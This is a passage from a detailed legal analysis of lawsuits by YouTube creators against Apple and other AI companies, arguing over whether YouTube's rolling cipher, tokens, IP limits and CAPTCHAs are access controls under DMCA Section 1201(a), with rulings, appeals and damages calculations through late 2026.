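To support their reading, Ted Entertainment and the other plaintiffs cite the dictionary definition of "access" that Judge Underhill used in *Yout*, which is the freedom or ability to "obtain or make use of" something. They also note that Congress did not write "view" or "watch". These points are consistent with their theory but do not establish it, because people who stream a video also make use of it.

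The creators also say they alleged that Apple obtained the works themselves, and not separate "files", only to rule out the objection that Apple had taken something other than copyrighted works. This explanation considerably weakens Apple's claim that the allegation was a concession, but it does not settle what the statute means by "work".

*VidAngel* supports the creators better than the definition does, because the Ninth Circuit found a violation without asking whether the digital copy was a separate work. The creators' policy argument is less convincing. They claim that owners would never offer videos for on-demand streaming if Section 1201(a) did not protect the files. In *MDY*, the Ninth Circuit did say that Congress wanted to encourage owners to put their works online. But without that protection, owners could still bring infringement claims against people who copied their videos and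 Section 1201(b) claims against sellers of ripping tools.

### One measure with two functions

Third, the creators answer that YouTube's measures can restrict downloading and still be access controls. Under *VidAngel*, one measure can do both, and the creators add that the Copyright Office calls such measures "merged access and copy controls".

Apple repeated its earlier answer that such a measure must control access before it limits use. That fairly describes the protection on a DVD. If the amended complaint is accurate, it also describes the rolling cipher, because YouTube's server does not send the video to software that has not unscrambled the value, whether the software is meant to play the video or save it.

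Ted Entertainment and the other plaintiffs also challenged the decisions Apple cited. They obtained the complaint from *Hattler v. Ashton*, one of Apple's main authorities, and found that it described no technical measure. *Lasica v. AOL*, about a photograph on Flickr, was a tentative ruling under Section 1201(b), and the plaintiff in that case had not alleged a measure that controlled access either. In a 2012 case against the University of California, a judge found that copying DVDs the university had lawfully acquired was not a violation. The plaintiffs argue that *VidAngel* made that reasoning obsolete.

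They also point to a footnote in *VidAngel* in which the Ninth Circuit declined to rely on decisions about the federal hacking law when it interpreted Section 1201(a). This is a problem for Apple's use of *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, which concerned the hacking law.

The creators are less careful when they count the decisions on their own side. They say eight courts had considered and rejected Apple's arguments about YouTube's measures, three of them in the week before they filed their brief. They include Judge Hellerstein's ruling against Udio among the eight, but he had left open whether the measures are access controls.

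### Measures that viewers do not notice

Apple argued that an access control must require some act from every user, such as entering a password. The creators responded that in *MDY* the Ninth Circuit accepted Warden, a bot detector, as an access control even though it required no action from players.

*MDY* also helps the creators answer one of Apple's arguments. The amended complaint describes the IP limits as conditions on "continued access", which Apple took to mean that users already have access before the limits apply. But the Ninth Circuit had said in *MDY* that an access control can block people at the start and also "revoke access" after a later check, as Warden did.

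According to Ted Entertainment and the other plaintiffs, YouTube also checks the IP address of every request before it sends anything. This makes the IP limits more like Warden's first scan, but it does not fully answer the Copyright Office, which reasoned that people comply with a rate limit by holding back, not by supplying information. The plaintiffs reply that the Office called its record "thin", but that remark was about rotating IP addresses, not about whether rate limits control access.

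Their treatment of *Couponcabin*, in which a website had blocked some providers' traffic, is also weak. They say the claim in that case failed because the blocking was plainly ineffective, but elsewhere in the same brief they quote *MDY* for the rule that an access control does not have to be strong. Their better argument is that a decision from Indiana does not bind a California judge.

The creators have three earlier rulings on CAPTCHAs from federal trial judges in California, two in cases brought by Ticketmaster and one in a case brought by Craigslist. In *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007), the judge found that a CAPTCHA "regulates access to a copyrighted work" because it requires the user to apply information. But Ticketmaster showed its test to ordinary ticket buyers, while YouTube shows one only when traffic looks suspicious. The creators answer that a burglar alarm is working normally even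 when it stays silent for the homeowner. That comparison suits a CAPTCHA, which requires an answer when it appears, better than an IP limit, which refuses further requests.

### Whether valid links and tokens make a difference

Apple's compliance argument has support in the case law. In *Adobe v. A&S Electronics* (2015), a judge in Judge Seeborg's district dismissed a circumvention claim over the unauthorized distribution of genuine Adobe license keys. In *I.M.S. v. Berkshire* (2004), a New York judge held that logging in with someone else's password was not circumvention, because the intruder had bypassed the owner's permission, not the protective measure itself. Apple acknowledged that some courts disagree but called them "a distinct minority".

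Ted Entertainment and the other creators answer that YouTube never gave Apple a key. The defendants in *Adobe* and *I.M.S.* used genuine credentials in the normal way. The creators allege that Apple's tools copied or extracted what YouTube's player generates and used it elsewhere, which they compare to studying a lock to forge a key. They add that VidAngel also began with something valid, discs it had bought lawfully.

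How well this works depends on the measure:

- **Rolling cipher.** This is the creators' clearest case. A tool such as yt-dlp gives YouTube's server the value it expects, so Apple can call the resulting request "valid". But DeCSS also decrypted DVDs correctly, and the Second Circuit still treated it as a circumvention tool. The creators go too far in saying that yt-dlp descrambles "a scrambled work", because the cipher scrambles part of an address, but they can still rely on "avoid" and "bypass".
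- **Proof-of-origin tokens.** The creators allege that Apple extracted, replicated, spoofed or reused them. Apple concentrates on reuse, which resembles borrowing a password. Spoofing a token is much closer to forging a key, and the creators do not have to prove at this stage which method Apple used.
- **Session URLs.** Apple allegedly kept obtaining fresh links. If YouTube issued them in the normal way, this looks like compliance. The creators respond that Apple generated its requests outside the authorized player, but the paragraphs they cite for this are mainly about the rolling cipher.
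- **IP limits and CAPTCHAs.** The amended complaint compares changing addresses to "returning to a checkpoint in a fresh disguise" after a guard has turned the person away. Apple embraced the comparison, arguing that YouTube then let its software through like anyone else's, which made Apple an authorized user. It is difficult to reconcile this with an allegation that YouTube had just blocked the same user.

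### The request to destroy the files

Apple did not include a request to strike in its second motion. The creators had revised the relief they wanted, but Apple said in a footnote that the revised relief was still improper and that it would raise the issue again if the complaint survived.

The creators now asked the court to order the "impoundment and remedial destruction" of the video files that Apple obtained through circumvention. Apple objected that the DMCA does not cover what happens to a work after circumvention. The creators replied that Apple was confusing what makes a defendant liable with what a court can order afterward. They cited the DMCA's provision on injunctions and *Apple v. Psystar* (2011), in which Apple itself won an order to destroy infringing products. *Psystar* is an imperfect precedent because it involved copyright infringement as well as circumvention.

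Another part of the same provision, section 1203(b)(6), fits the request better because it lets a court order the destruction of "any device or product involved in the violation". It is debatable whether a downloaded video is such a product. An order limited to the downloaded files would not require Apple to destroy a model it had already trained on them.

### Where the sides disagreed about the law

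Some disagreements in these briefs are factual, such as whether YouTube's files have permanent public addresses and whether Apple forged its tokens. Judge Seeborg could not decide those against the creators on a motion to dismiss. Three disagreements would remain even if every factual allegation in the amended complaint were true.

The most important question is whether Section 1201(a) still covers other routes to a work when there is an authorized way to watch it. If it doesn't, Apple wins on all five measures, however they work. Otherwise, the creators can treat reaching the file as a separate form of access.

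The sides also disagree about whether an access control must require something from every user, which matters most for the IP limits and CAPTCHAs. The creators could lose on both and still have a claim, because the rolling cipher, session URLs and tokens allegedly operate every time a video is played.

Finally, the parties disagree about whether software "avoids" or "bypasses" a measure when it gets the server's approval by supplying what the server requires. Apple's position would protect someone who uses a genuine credential without permission, but it is harder to defend when the software made the credential itself.

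## Other judges on the same question, July to November 2026

While Apple's motions were before Judge Seeborg, judges in California, New York and Massachusetts were deciding similar motions. On July 20, Google lost a claim it had brought. Between July 31 and early November, Judge Seeborg's October 9 ruling and six others let Section 1201(a) claims over scraping go forward. All of them came before trial, and the judges gave different reasons for thinking that a work anyone can see might still have an access control.

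### The creators' other suits

Ted Entertainment, Matt Fisher and Golfholics have sued six other companies on the same theory. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos* (2026), a map of US litigation dated August 29, names the judge in each case:

| Defendant | Court | Judge | Latest reported status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Northern District of California | Davila | Motion to dismiss filed February 23, hearing set for May 28, no reported ruling |
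| Meta | Northern District of California | Tigar | No reported ruling |
| ByteDance | Northern District of California | Corley | Motion to dismiss denied October 2 |
| Snap | Central District of California | Birotte | Motion to dismiss denied August 19 |
| OpenAI | Northern District of California | Labson Freeman | Hearing on motion to dismiss set for December 17 |
| Amazon | Western District of Washington | Whitehead | Motion to dismiss filed, no reported ruling |

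The complaints differ. The one against Nvidia dates from November 26, 2025, more than four months before the Apple suit. According to Nvidia's *Notice of Motion and Motion to Dismiss* (2026), that complaint identified only two technical measures: occasional updates to YouTube's programming interfaces that interfere with downloaders, and the blocking of IP addresses that make too many requests. It also treated the Terms of Service as a protective measure, and Nvidia correctly objected that terms of service cannot be an access control. By April 2026 the creators were pleading five measures and explaining how each works, so a ruling for Nvidia on the first complaint would have limited bearing on the Apple case.

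The OpenAI case is closer to Apple's. Ted Entertainment (2026) and the other creators filed their oppositions to both companies' motions on the same day, and in the OpenAI filing they again argue that authorization to stream a work is not authorization to obtain its files. Judge Labson Freeman does not have to follow other trial judges in the district, but two of them have ruled for the same plaintiffs.

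### SearchGuard, and who can sue over it

SerpApi sells a tool that scrapes Google's search results. Google tries to block such tools with SearchGuard, which uses CAPTCHAs and small tests that run in the visitor's browser. Google and Reddit each sued SerpApi for getting past SearchGuard, with opposite results.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, of the Northern District of California, dismissed Google's DMCA claims on July 20. According to Loeb & Loeb, the claims failed because Google said that it had licenses but did not allege what they provide. The statute covers a technological measure only if it operates with the copyright owner's authority, and Google does not own most of what appears in its search results.

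This was a clear win for a defendant, but Apple could make little use of it because the creators own their videos and allege that they authorized YouTube to protect the videos.

On July 31, Judge Paul Engelmayer in Manhattan let most of Reddit's suit proceed. Reddit had accused the AI search company Perplexity of using SerpApi's tool to collect users' posts that appear as snippets in Google's results. Engelmayer found the necessary authority in a chain of agreements from Reddit's users to Reddit and from Reddit to Google. He held that a copyright owner has to approve the use of measures to control access, but not the particular measure. That holding also helps the creators, who did not choose or design the rolling cipher.

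SerpApi and Perplexity argued, much as Apple did, that SearchGuard cannot control access to text that any person can read. Judge Engelmayer answered that SearchGuard distinguishes people from software, and compared it to facial recognition that opens a front door only for residents. On this reasoning, a work can be open to the public but closed to bots. The comparison slightly favors Reddit, because a house is closed to most people, whereas Google shows its results to any person.

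He also found circumvention plausible. SerpApi had allegedly routed its requests through other computers and disguised its software as an ordinary browser, which resembles what the creators say Apple did to get around YouTube's IP limits. Perplexity could be liable for circumvention even though the tool was SerpApi's, because Perplexity allegedly set the parameters and ran the queries itself. This could matter in the Apple case, where it is still uncertain who downloaded the videos.

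Judge Engelmayer dismissed Reddit's Section 1201(b) claim. He reasoned that SearchGuard controls access to the content, not what people do with it afterward, and that treating it as both kinds of measure would blur a distinction Congress drew. He also dismissed two state-law claims, for unjust enrichment and unfair competition.

### Suno and the free DVD player

Record companies led by UMG had sued the AI music company Suno for copyright infringement. In May 2025 Suno told them, in answer to a formal written question, that it had downloaded audio from YouTube using tools that included yt-dlp. The record companies then asked to add a claim under Section 1201(a). Suno opposed this as futile, so Judge F. Dennis Saylor IV, in Massachusetts, had to apply the same test as on a motion to dismiss. He allowed the claim on August 18, 2026.

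Judge Saylor's *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' First Motion to Amend the Complaint* (2026) has the most careful reasoning on public availability among the rulings in this period. He begins with the statute's definition, under which a measure controls access if it requires an authorized process "to gain access to the work". Because that definition allows for some people getting in, the public's ability to watch through YouTube's player does not show that the cipher fails to control access. The relevant question is whether the player itself has to go through the cipher.

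Judge Saylor reasoned that if it does, *Lexmark* does not apply, because no one had suggested that people could readily reach the recordings on YouTube except through its player. YouTube would then have one authorized means of access, as a DVD does. He added that under Suno's theory, DVD encryption would stop being an access control if the studios gave away a licensed player with every disc.

Nine days later, ByteDance challenged this comparison in its own case, in its *Reply in Support of Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs' First Amended Complaint* (2026). It argued that even if the player were free, the film on the disc would be unintelligible until decrypted, whereas YouTube's cipher scrambles only an address. Apple had made the same point about the address, and the creators' answer about a lock on a door applies here too.

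The record companies had not explained in their complaint how playback works, and Judge Saylor inferred that the player must unscramble the file URL. He said the issue "cannot be resolved on the pleadings". The creators' amended complaint against Apple fills that gap by alleging that the cipher operates at every playback.

Parts of the order favor Apple. Judge Saylor accepted that a person who uses the authorized process without permission has not circumvented anything, citing *I.M.S. v. Berkshire*, a case about a borrowed password. He did not know whether yt-dlp uses a key that YouTube issued, bypasses the cipher, or does something in between. If evidence shows that it uses an issued key, Suno could win even though the cipher is an access control, and Apple's argument about compliance would be much stronger.

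On August 20, in *Justice v. Suno*, Judge Saylor followed his earlier ruling and dismissed only a state-law claim. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Saylor denies Suno's motion to dismiss except to state law claim* (2026) reports that he held YouTube's measures to be access controls, "not simply 'copy controls'". That goes further than his earlier order, which found the claim plausible and left the classification to the evidence. ByteDance's brief describes the second ruling as also leaving the cipher for factual development.

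### Snap

The creators' own theory first succeeded against Snap, whose researchers had built Panda-70M. On August 19, Judge André Birotte Jr. of the Central District of California ruled that Snap had to face the claim. According to MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Snap In Scraping Battle* (2026), the alleged purpose was to train models that make videos from text or images.

The fullest account of Judge Birotte's reasoning comes from ByteDance, which opposes his ruling. ByteDance told the judge in its own case that Judge Birotte had treated a restriction to YouTube's "authorized streaming architecture" as a restriction on access to the work. Judge Birotte accepted that the rolling cipher may also limit downloading. He also cited *MDY* for the point that an access control can operate after a person has first gained access. That point would help the creators' argument about the IP limits and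 CAPTCHAs.

If this account is fair, the Snap ruling is broader than Judge Saylor's. Judge Saylor asked what the player must do before a video plays. Judge Birotte seems to have found it enough that YouTube authorizes one way of receiving videos and Snap allegedly used another. His reasoning is close to the creators' argument about permission.

ByteDance's main complaint was that Judge Birotte had considered YouTube's system as a whole rather than each measure separately. The objection has some force, because the statute defines an access control by what "the measure" requires, and the five measures do different things. But the creators need only one of them to qualify, so a judge can let the claim proceed without ruling on all five.

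### ByteDance and the question of harm

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, faced a complaint about the same five measures. It argued that these were copy controls and objected on two grounds to the creators' right to sue.

Federal courts can hear a claim only if the plaintiff has suffered harm that is traceable to the conduct at issue. ByteDance argued that any harm came from copying the videos and training on them, and that Section 1201(a) prohibits neither. The complaint listed six kinds of harm, four of which depended on views: advertising revenue, Premium revenue, progress toward joining YouTube's revenue-sharing program, and promotion by YouTube's recommendation system. ByteDance pointed out that no one views advertisements when software downloads a file, and that the company would hardly have played more than 100 million clips through YouTube's player if it had not downloaded them.

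That answer is strong on lost views but weaker on the other two harms, lost payment for the videos and loss of control over them. ByteDance replied that the creators had identified no comparable license, offer or negotiation. In the Reddit case, Judge Engelmayer had accepted lost licensing income as a harm because SerpApi's tool removed Perplexity's incentive to pay, but Reddit could point to other AI companies that had already paid. The creators' simplest response was that none of their losses would have happened without the circumvention.

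ByteDance also objected that the measures belong to YouTube. The DMCA lets "any person injured by a violation" sue, but ByteDance argued that a creator who has "delegated technical implementation" to a platform is not injured when someone defeats the platform's security. It warned that otherwise every musician on Spotify and every artist on Instagram could sue scrapers for bypassing those companies' defenses.

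This argument, combined with the ruling against Google, would leave very few people able to sue. Google had not shown that the copyright owners authorized SearchGuard, which it operates, and the creators own their videos but do not operate YouTube's measures. Excluding both is hard to reconcile with the words "any person injured", which Judge Engelmayer had read broadly.

On the central issue, ByteDance offered a better comparison than Apple's painting. It argued that if the creators are right about *VidAngel*, a lock on a cinema's projection booth controls access to the film even while the audience is watching it. Most people would say the lock protects the reel. But someone who breaks in and takes the reel gets something a ticket doesn't provide, much like the burglar in the House committee's locked-room comparison.

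On October 2, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to dismiss YouTube creators' suit against ByteDance. Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit* reports that she found it plausible that the creators had suffered harm and that ByteDance had circumvented "at least some" of YouTube's protections. MediaPost's *ByteDance Must Face Suit Over Scraping* (2026) names MagicVideo, which makes videos from text and images, among the models at issue.

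The complaint that survived was in some ways weaker than the one Apple faced. It still alleged that people "can watch and listen to videos for free" and that YouTube "locks users from downloading copies". ByteDance quoted both passages as proof that YouTube's measures control copying. The creators had dropped "for free" from their amended complaint against Apple.

### Runway AI

Other YouTube creators brought the suits against Runway AI, which also makes video generators. Ace Cam sued in Manhattan on February 18, and Businessing followed on February 27. AI Law Wiki's *Businessing LLC v Runway AI Inc* reports that the court consolidated the two cases.

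Businessing alleged that Runway had scraped YouTube files with a video-downloading program. Bloomberg Law's *YouTube Creator Sues AI Video Generator Over Video Scraping* (2026) reports that the complaint invokes bans on bypassing both access controls and copy controls. The law bans bypassing access controls but not copy controls, so a claim over Runway's own downloading still depends on showing that there was an access control.

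In early November the judge declined to dismiss the case against Runway AI. Law360's *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says* reports that he found the allegations sufficient at this stage. The August map lists the judge as Kaplan. Lewis Kaplan, of that court, decided *Reimerdes*, the first of the DVD cases, in 2000.

### The rulings compared

| Date in 2026 | Case | Plausible access control | Circumvention | What failed |
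|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 20 | *Google v. SerpApi* | No, because Google alleged too little about its licenses | Claim dismissed | Google's DMCA claims |
| July 31 | *Reddit v. SerpApi* | SearchGuard | Plausible against SerpApi and Perplexity | Section 1201(b) claim and two state-law claims |
| August 18 | *UMG v. Suno* | Rolling cipher, subject to evidence about playback | Plausible, subject to evidence about yt-dlp | Nothing |
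| August 19 | *Ted Entertainment v. Snap* | Rolling cipher, as part of YouTube's streaming system | Plausible | Nothing reported |
| August 20 | *Justice v. Suno* | Rolling cipher, following *UMG* | Plausible | One state-law claim |
| October 2 | *Ted Entertainment v. ByteDance* | At least some of the five measures | Plausible for at least some | Nothing reported |
| Early November | Runway AI cases | Allegations sufficient | Allegations sufficient | Nothing reported |

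The judges' results look more alike than their reasoning. Judge Saylor's reason for setting *Lexmark* aside would no longer hold if discovery showed that YouTube's player can obtain a working address without unscrambling anything. Judge Birotte's approach, as ByteDance describes it, would be less affected by that finding.

Judge Engelmayer's reasoning does not require an ordinary visitor to do anything, so it most strongly supports the claims based on CAPTCHAs and IP limits, which most YouTube viewers never encounter. ByteDance tried to distinguish the Reddit case by arguing that SearchGuard stood between automated visitors and the search results, whereas two bots can request the same YouTube video and only one of them may get a CAPTCHA. That distinction is fair, but it suggests more that YouTube's bot screening is inconsistent than that the screening controls something other than access.

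The judges may also disagree about circumvention. Judge Saylor requires more than passing through the authorized process without permission, while Judge Engelmayer accepts that software can circumvent a check by imitating a human visitor. These positions are compatible when the software forges whatever the check tests for, but harder to reconcile when it only switches to a new IP address or reuses a genuine token, and the creators accuse Apple of both.

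ByteDance's broadest argument against all of the YouTube rulings was that if every barrier to a file is an access control, Section 1201(b) has no streaming copy controls left to cover. This overstates the problem, because software that stops a viewer from recording the screen acts after the video has arrived and would still be a copy control. But the rulings do make the category of copy controls much smaller, and it would no longer include the streaming example in *Lexmark*.

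### Amazon's defense

Amazon's main reported argument is about evidence, not about what counts as access. The creators accuse Amazon of scraping millions of videos to train its video generator, Nova Reel. Law360's *Amazon Says YouTubers' DMCA Suit Rests On 'Guesswork'* reports that Amazon called the allegations "entirely speculative" because the creators had not linked the company to particular datasets.

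Apple could not easily make the same argument, because its researchers had named Panda-70M in a published paper. The creators have no similar link for Amazon, so they have to persuade the Seattle court that Amazon probably used YouTube videos, that theirs were among them, and that Amazon got past YouTube's measures to fetch them. The judge could rule for Amazon on any of these points without deciding whether the rolling cipher is an access control, so a victory for Amazon might not help Apple.

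A recent California decision gives the argument some support. On August 20, a court dismissed the infringement suit in *Tanzer v. Adobe* because the complaint lacked facts showing that Adobe had trained its model on the plaintiffs' works. ByteDance quotes the ruling as requiring that inference to be "plausible rather than merely possible". ByteDance made a milder version of this objection in its own case, noting that the creators offered yt-dlp only as an example of what it might have used. Judge Corley let that case go ahead anyway.

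The record companies suing Suno learned how it had obtained its recordings only because they already had an infringement claim, which let them demand answers. The creators have no infringement claim against Amazon. If Amazon's defense succeeds, companies that publish little about their training data will be harder to sue than companies whose researchers describe it openly, as Apple's did.

### Appeals

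No appeal from any of these rulings had been reported by early December 2026. A defendant who loses a motion to dismiss usually has to wait for a final judgment before appealing, unless the trial judge and the appeals court both agree to an early review. Google could in principle appeal its loss sooner if its case has ended, but an appeal about the terms of its licenses might not require the court to decide what "access" means.

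The closest appeal is still *Yout v. RIAA*, which the Second Circuit heard in February 2024. Chambers' *DMCA Section 1201 Claims* notes that several outside briefs in that appeal make the same copy-control argument as the AI companies' motions. In April 2026, Judge Hellerstein invited the parties in the Udio case to tell him when the Second Circuit ruled, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Hellerstein denies Udio's motion to dismiss DMCA anti-circumvention claim* (2026). ByteDance's brief of late August disputes a series of trial rulings on YouTube's measures but cites no appellate decision about them.

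A ruling in *Yout* would bind the New York judges handling the Udio, Reddit and Runway cases, but not the judges in California, where Apple and most of the creators' other defendants are. Only the Ninth Circuit or the Supreme Court can settle the question for those judges, and Judge Saylor noted in August that the Supreme Court had never interpreted the ban on circumvention.

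## The ruling of October 9, 2026 and what is at stake

Judge Seeborg ruled for the creators on October 9, 2026, eight days after the hearing date Apple had scheduled for its second motion. Their claim under Section 1201(a)(1)(A) survived, so both sides now have to produce evidence. If the creators win, damages could range from a few hundred dollars to billions, depending on whether the judge certifies a class and what he counts as one act of circumvention.

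### The judge's reasoning

Press reports give only an outline of the order. *Apple предстоит суд с авторами видео на YouTube* (2026), a summary of MediaPost's story in the Russian trade publication Sostav.ru, reports that the judge rejected Apple's argument that using publicly available videos does not necessarily mean getting past any protection. According to the summary, he said that YouTube limits access to videos through its own playback system, and that obtaining them in other ways may violate the platform's technical restrictions and terms of use.

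That responds to Apple's main argument, that anyone who can watch a video already has access to the work. According to ByteDance, Judge Birotte reasoned similarly in the Snap case, also relying on YouTube authorizing only one way to receive its videos.

Neither report explains how Judge Seeborg dealt with Apple's other two arguments, that the measures do not operate "in the ordinary course" and that ignoring or complying with a measure is not circumvention. But the creators had to allege both an access control and its circumvention, so he must have found both plausible for at least one of YouTube's five measures, though he did not have to rule on all five. The phrase "playback system" fits the rolling cipher, session URLs and proof-of-origin tokens, which allegedly operate whenever someone plays a video. It fits IP limits and CAPTCHAs less well, and Apple may still defeat the claim for those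 two.

The reference to YouTube's terms is harder to interpret because Sostav.ru's paraphrase is consistent with two readings. If the judge used the terms only to show that permission to stream a video does not extend to the file, his reasoning was sound. If he treated a breach of the terms as circumvention in itself, Apple would have a good argument on appeal.

### What the evidence still has to show

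The ruling means that the complaint, if its factual claims are true, plausibly describes a violation. Judge Seeborg did not decide whether Apple downloaded the creators' videos, what software it used, or whether YouTube's measures work as the creators say. Sostav.ru notes that the court still has to weigh the evidence and decide whether Apple broke the law.

Apple's next step was to answer the complaint, which federal rules require within 14 days after a judge denies a motion to dismiss. That put the deadline at about October 23 unless the judge changed it. The MediaPost and Sostav.ru reports were published on October 12, so they do not cover Apple's answer or anything later.

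In an answer, a defendant must admit or deny each allegation, or state that it does not know enough to do either. Apple could hardly claim not to know whether its own servers downloaded anything, so it would have to take a position on that question, which its motions had avoided. But it could deny many paragraphs without revealing much, because the creators mix factual allegations with legal conclusions such as "circumvented". Apple would also list its defenses in the answer. These might include fair use, which the Ninth Circuit left open in *MDY*.

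Apple should have the best evidence of what it fetched, including any download logs, the code it ran and its contracts with data suppliers. YouTube has the best evidence of how its measures work, but it is not a party, so the lawyers would need subpoenas to get its documents or question its engineers. YouTube has a reason to resist, since a detailed public account of its defenses would help scrapers, though judges often keep such material confidential.

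YouTube's evidence could change the outcome. If its engineers testified that a player can get a working file URL without unscrambling anything, the creators' best-supported allegation would fail, and Apple could argue again that there was an open route to the videos, as there was to the program in *Lexmark*. If they confirmed that the server refuses every request without the unscrambled value, Apple would be left mainly with its legal arguments.

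Either side can ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial when the evidence leaves no real dispute about the important facts. Apple could then repeat its argument that the videos were public. Judge Seeborg's October ruling does not prevent him from accepting that argument after seeing more evidence.

Apple could also ask the Ninth Circuit for early review. Judge Seeborg would first have to find that the appeal raises a controlling legal question on which there is substantial ground for disagreement, and that an early answer could end the case sooner. The meaning of "access" is a good candidate, because a decision for Apple would dispose of all five measures. But most trial judges have so far ruled against Apple's position on YouTube, and the Ninth Circuit might prefer to wait for evidence about how the measures work.

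### The statutory range

Section 1203 of the Copyright Act sets statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 "per act of circumvention". A successful plaintiff can instead claim its actual losses and the defendant's resulting profits. Most YouTube creators would find those hard to prove, because they would need to show what someone would have paid to train on a particular golf lesson or podcast, or how much that one video added to Apple's profits.

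Some accounts of the case give much higher figures. AI Law Wiki's *Ted Entertainment v Apple Inc* lists damages of up to $150,000 per violation, and Gadget Review's *Apple Faces Lawsuit From Three YouTubers Over AI Video Scraping* reports "DMCA damages of $750-$30,000 per work". These figures come from a different provision, Section 504(c), which covers copyright infringement and ordinarily allows $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful.

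Ted Entertainment and the other plaintiffs did not sue for infringement, and neither figure appears in their April complaint. They asked for the maximum that Section 1203 allows for each violation, without naming an amount. The $150,000 figure is 60 times that maximum. At $150,000 each, all the source videos in Panda-70M would come to about $465 billion.

The creators may have contributed to the confusion by describing Apple's "acts of infringement" as willful. Willfulness raises the maximum damages for infringement, but Section 1203 has no higher tier for willful circumvention. A court could still consider Apple's state of mind when choosing an amount between $200 and $2,500. The court can triple the damages only if a defendant commits another violation within three years of a judgment against that defendant.

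Section 1203 also lets a court reduce or cancel the award if the defendant proves that it did not know, and had no reason to believe, that its acts were a violation. Apple's argument that the videos were public could matter here even if it fails as a defense to liability. Apple could point out that no appeals court had ruled on YouTube's measures when the alleged downloading occurred. But Judge Underhill had ruled in *Yout* in 2022, and YouTube's terms forbade unauthorized downloading.

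### What counts as one act

If Apple fetched 1,000 videos and each fetch was one act of circumvention, statutory damages would be between $200,000 and $2.5 million. If it fetched all 3,098,462 source videos that the creators count in Panda-70M, the range would be about $620 million to $7.7 billion.

Other ways of counting give very different totals:

| What counts as one act | 1,000 videos | 3,098,462 source videos |
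|---|---|---|
| The whole downloading operation | $200 to $2,500 | $200 to $2,500 |
| Each video | $200,000 to $2.5 million | $620 million to $7.7 billion |
| Each of the five measures, for each video | $1 million to $12.5 million | $3.1 billion to $38.7 billion |
| Each clip | $4.6 million to $57 million | $14.2 billion to $177 billion |

The clip figures assume about 23 clips per video, the creators' average. A court could in theory count even more acts, because YouTube allegedly checks a token with every request for a segment of a video.

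The creators favor counting by clip, but this assumes that Apple had to return to YouTube for each clip, which is doubtful. The word "act" somewhat supports counting each measure separately, if Apple's software did something different to get past each measure. But a single request could satisfy the cipher, the session URL and the token together.

At the other extreme, Apple could argue that setting up and running one system was a single act, however many videos the system collected. The best comparison for Apple is *McClatchey v. Associated Press* (2007), which concerned a neighboring part of the DMCA that protects copyright notices and similar information. A Pennsylvania judge treated sending a photograph to many subscribers as one violation, because the number of recipients did not change what the news agency had done. The comparison is weak, though, because Apple's software would have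 had to request each video separately and, if the complaint is right, unscramble a value for each one.

Counting by video is therefore the most natural approach. It also matches the 2019 verdict in *Disney v. VidAngel*, in which the jury awarded $1,250 per film for circumvention on 819 films, or about $1 million. Most of the $62.4 million verdict was for infringement, which the creators have not claimed against Apple.

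Even at the minimum of $200 each, three million videos would produce an award of more than $600 million. In *Wakefield v. ViSalus* (2022), a jury found more than 1.8 million unlawful automated calls, which produced an award of $925 million at the minimum of $500 per call. The Ninth Circuit sent the case back for the trial judge to consider whether the total was so severe that it violated the Constitution's guarantee of due process. Apple could make the same objection.

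A shareholder also sued Apple's executives and directors on the company's behalf, claiming that they knowingly used copyrighted material to develop its AI services despite the risk of litigation, according to Law360's *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement*.

### What the case is worth without a class

The billions of dollars in the table depend on a class action. The three plaintiffs have 508 videos in Panda-70M between them. Counting one act per video, their combined damages would be $101,600 to $1.27 million. Matt Fisher's eight videos would bring him $1,600 to $20,000.

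These sums help the creators argue for a class, because few people would sue Apple over a handful of videos. Section 1203 lets a court order the losing side to pay attorneys' fees, which makes individual suits somewhat more practical, but the plaintiff's lawyers would still risk years of unpaid work. Apple could not defeat certification on the size of the potential award alone, since the Ninth Circuit held in *Bateman v. American Multi-Cinema* (2010) that a judge may not refuse to certify a class because the total damages would be enormous or out of proportion to the harm.

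To certify a class for damages, Judge Seeborg would have to find that common questions outweigh individual ones. The creators have a good argument on liability, because how the rolling cipher works and whether it controls access are the same questions for every video, whether it is a podcast or a golf lesson. If Apple used the same software throughout, whether Apple circumvented the cipher should also have the same answer for all of them.

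In their complaint, however, Ted Entertainment and the other plaintiffs heavily emphasize that every video went into the same AI model. That point is less useful because the claim is about how Apple got the videos. Apple could reply that this varied from video to video, for instance if YouTube added measures during the downloading or if a supplier provided some of the videos.

### Identifying whose videos Apple fetched

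The creators say the class members are "readily ascertainable" from the video addresses in the datasets. But the Panda-70M list shows which videos Snap's researchers selected, not which ones Apple downloaded. The list draws on a dataset from 2022, and some of the videos had presumably disappeared from YouTube before Apple could have used it. Apple may also have downloaded only some of the listed videos.

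Apple's records could fill these gaps, if it kept them. They would be even more important for the datasets that Apple allegedly built itself, for which the creators have no list. The creators also acknowledge in the complaint that they do not know every dataset Apple used.

This need not prevent certification. The Ninth Circuit held in *Briseno v. ConAgra* (2017) that plaintiffs do not have to show in advance that there is an easy way to identify every class member. But the Supreme Court held in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) that each member must have suffered concrete harm to recover damages, so someone would eventually have to separate the videos that Apple fetched from those that were only on a list.

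The class would also be smaller than the dataset because it includes only people and companies in the United States, while people all over the world upload videos to YouTube. Some videos, such as those made by federal agencies, may have no copyright owner because US copyright law does not protect those agencies' works. The $620 million to $7.7 billion range therefore illustrates the arithmetic and probably overstates what this class could claim, even if Apple downloaded every video on the list.

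The creators left the court to decide when the class period starts. Copyright claims have a three-year time limit. Panda-70M came out about two years before the creators sued, so any downloading from it falls within that limit, but some of Apple's alleged scraping for its own datasets could be older.

### Proving who owns a video

Finding the channel that posted a video does not show who owns the copyright. Channels repost other people's footage, hire freelancers who may have kept their rights, and use music under license. Panda-70M includes many news and television clips, which broadcasters may own even if someone else uploaded them.

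Ted Entertainment's own channel illustrates the problem. In the complaint, the company credits its owners, Ethan and Hila Klein, with helping to define when reaction videos are fair use. A reaction video typically combines new commentary with clips of somebody else's work. Its maker generally owns the commentary but not the clips, so if Apple's software fetched the video, both the maker and the owner of the clips might claim injury.

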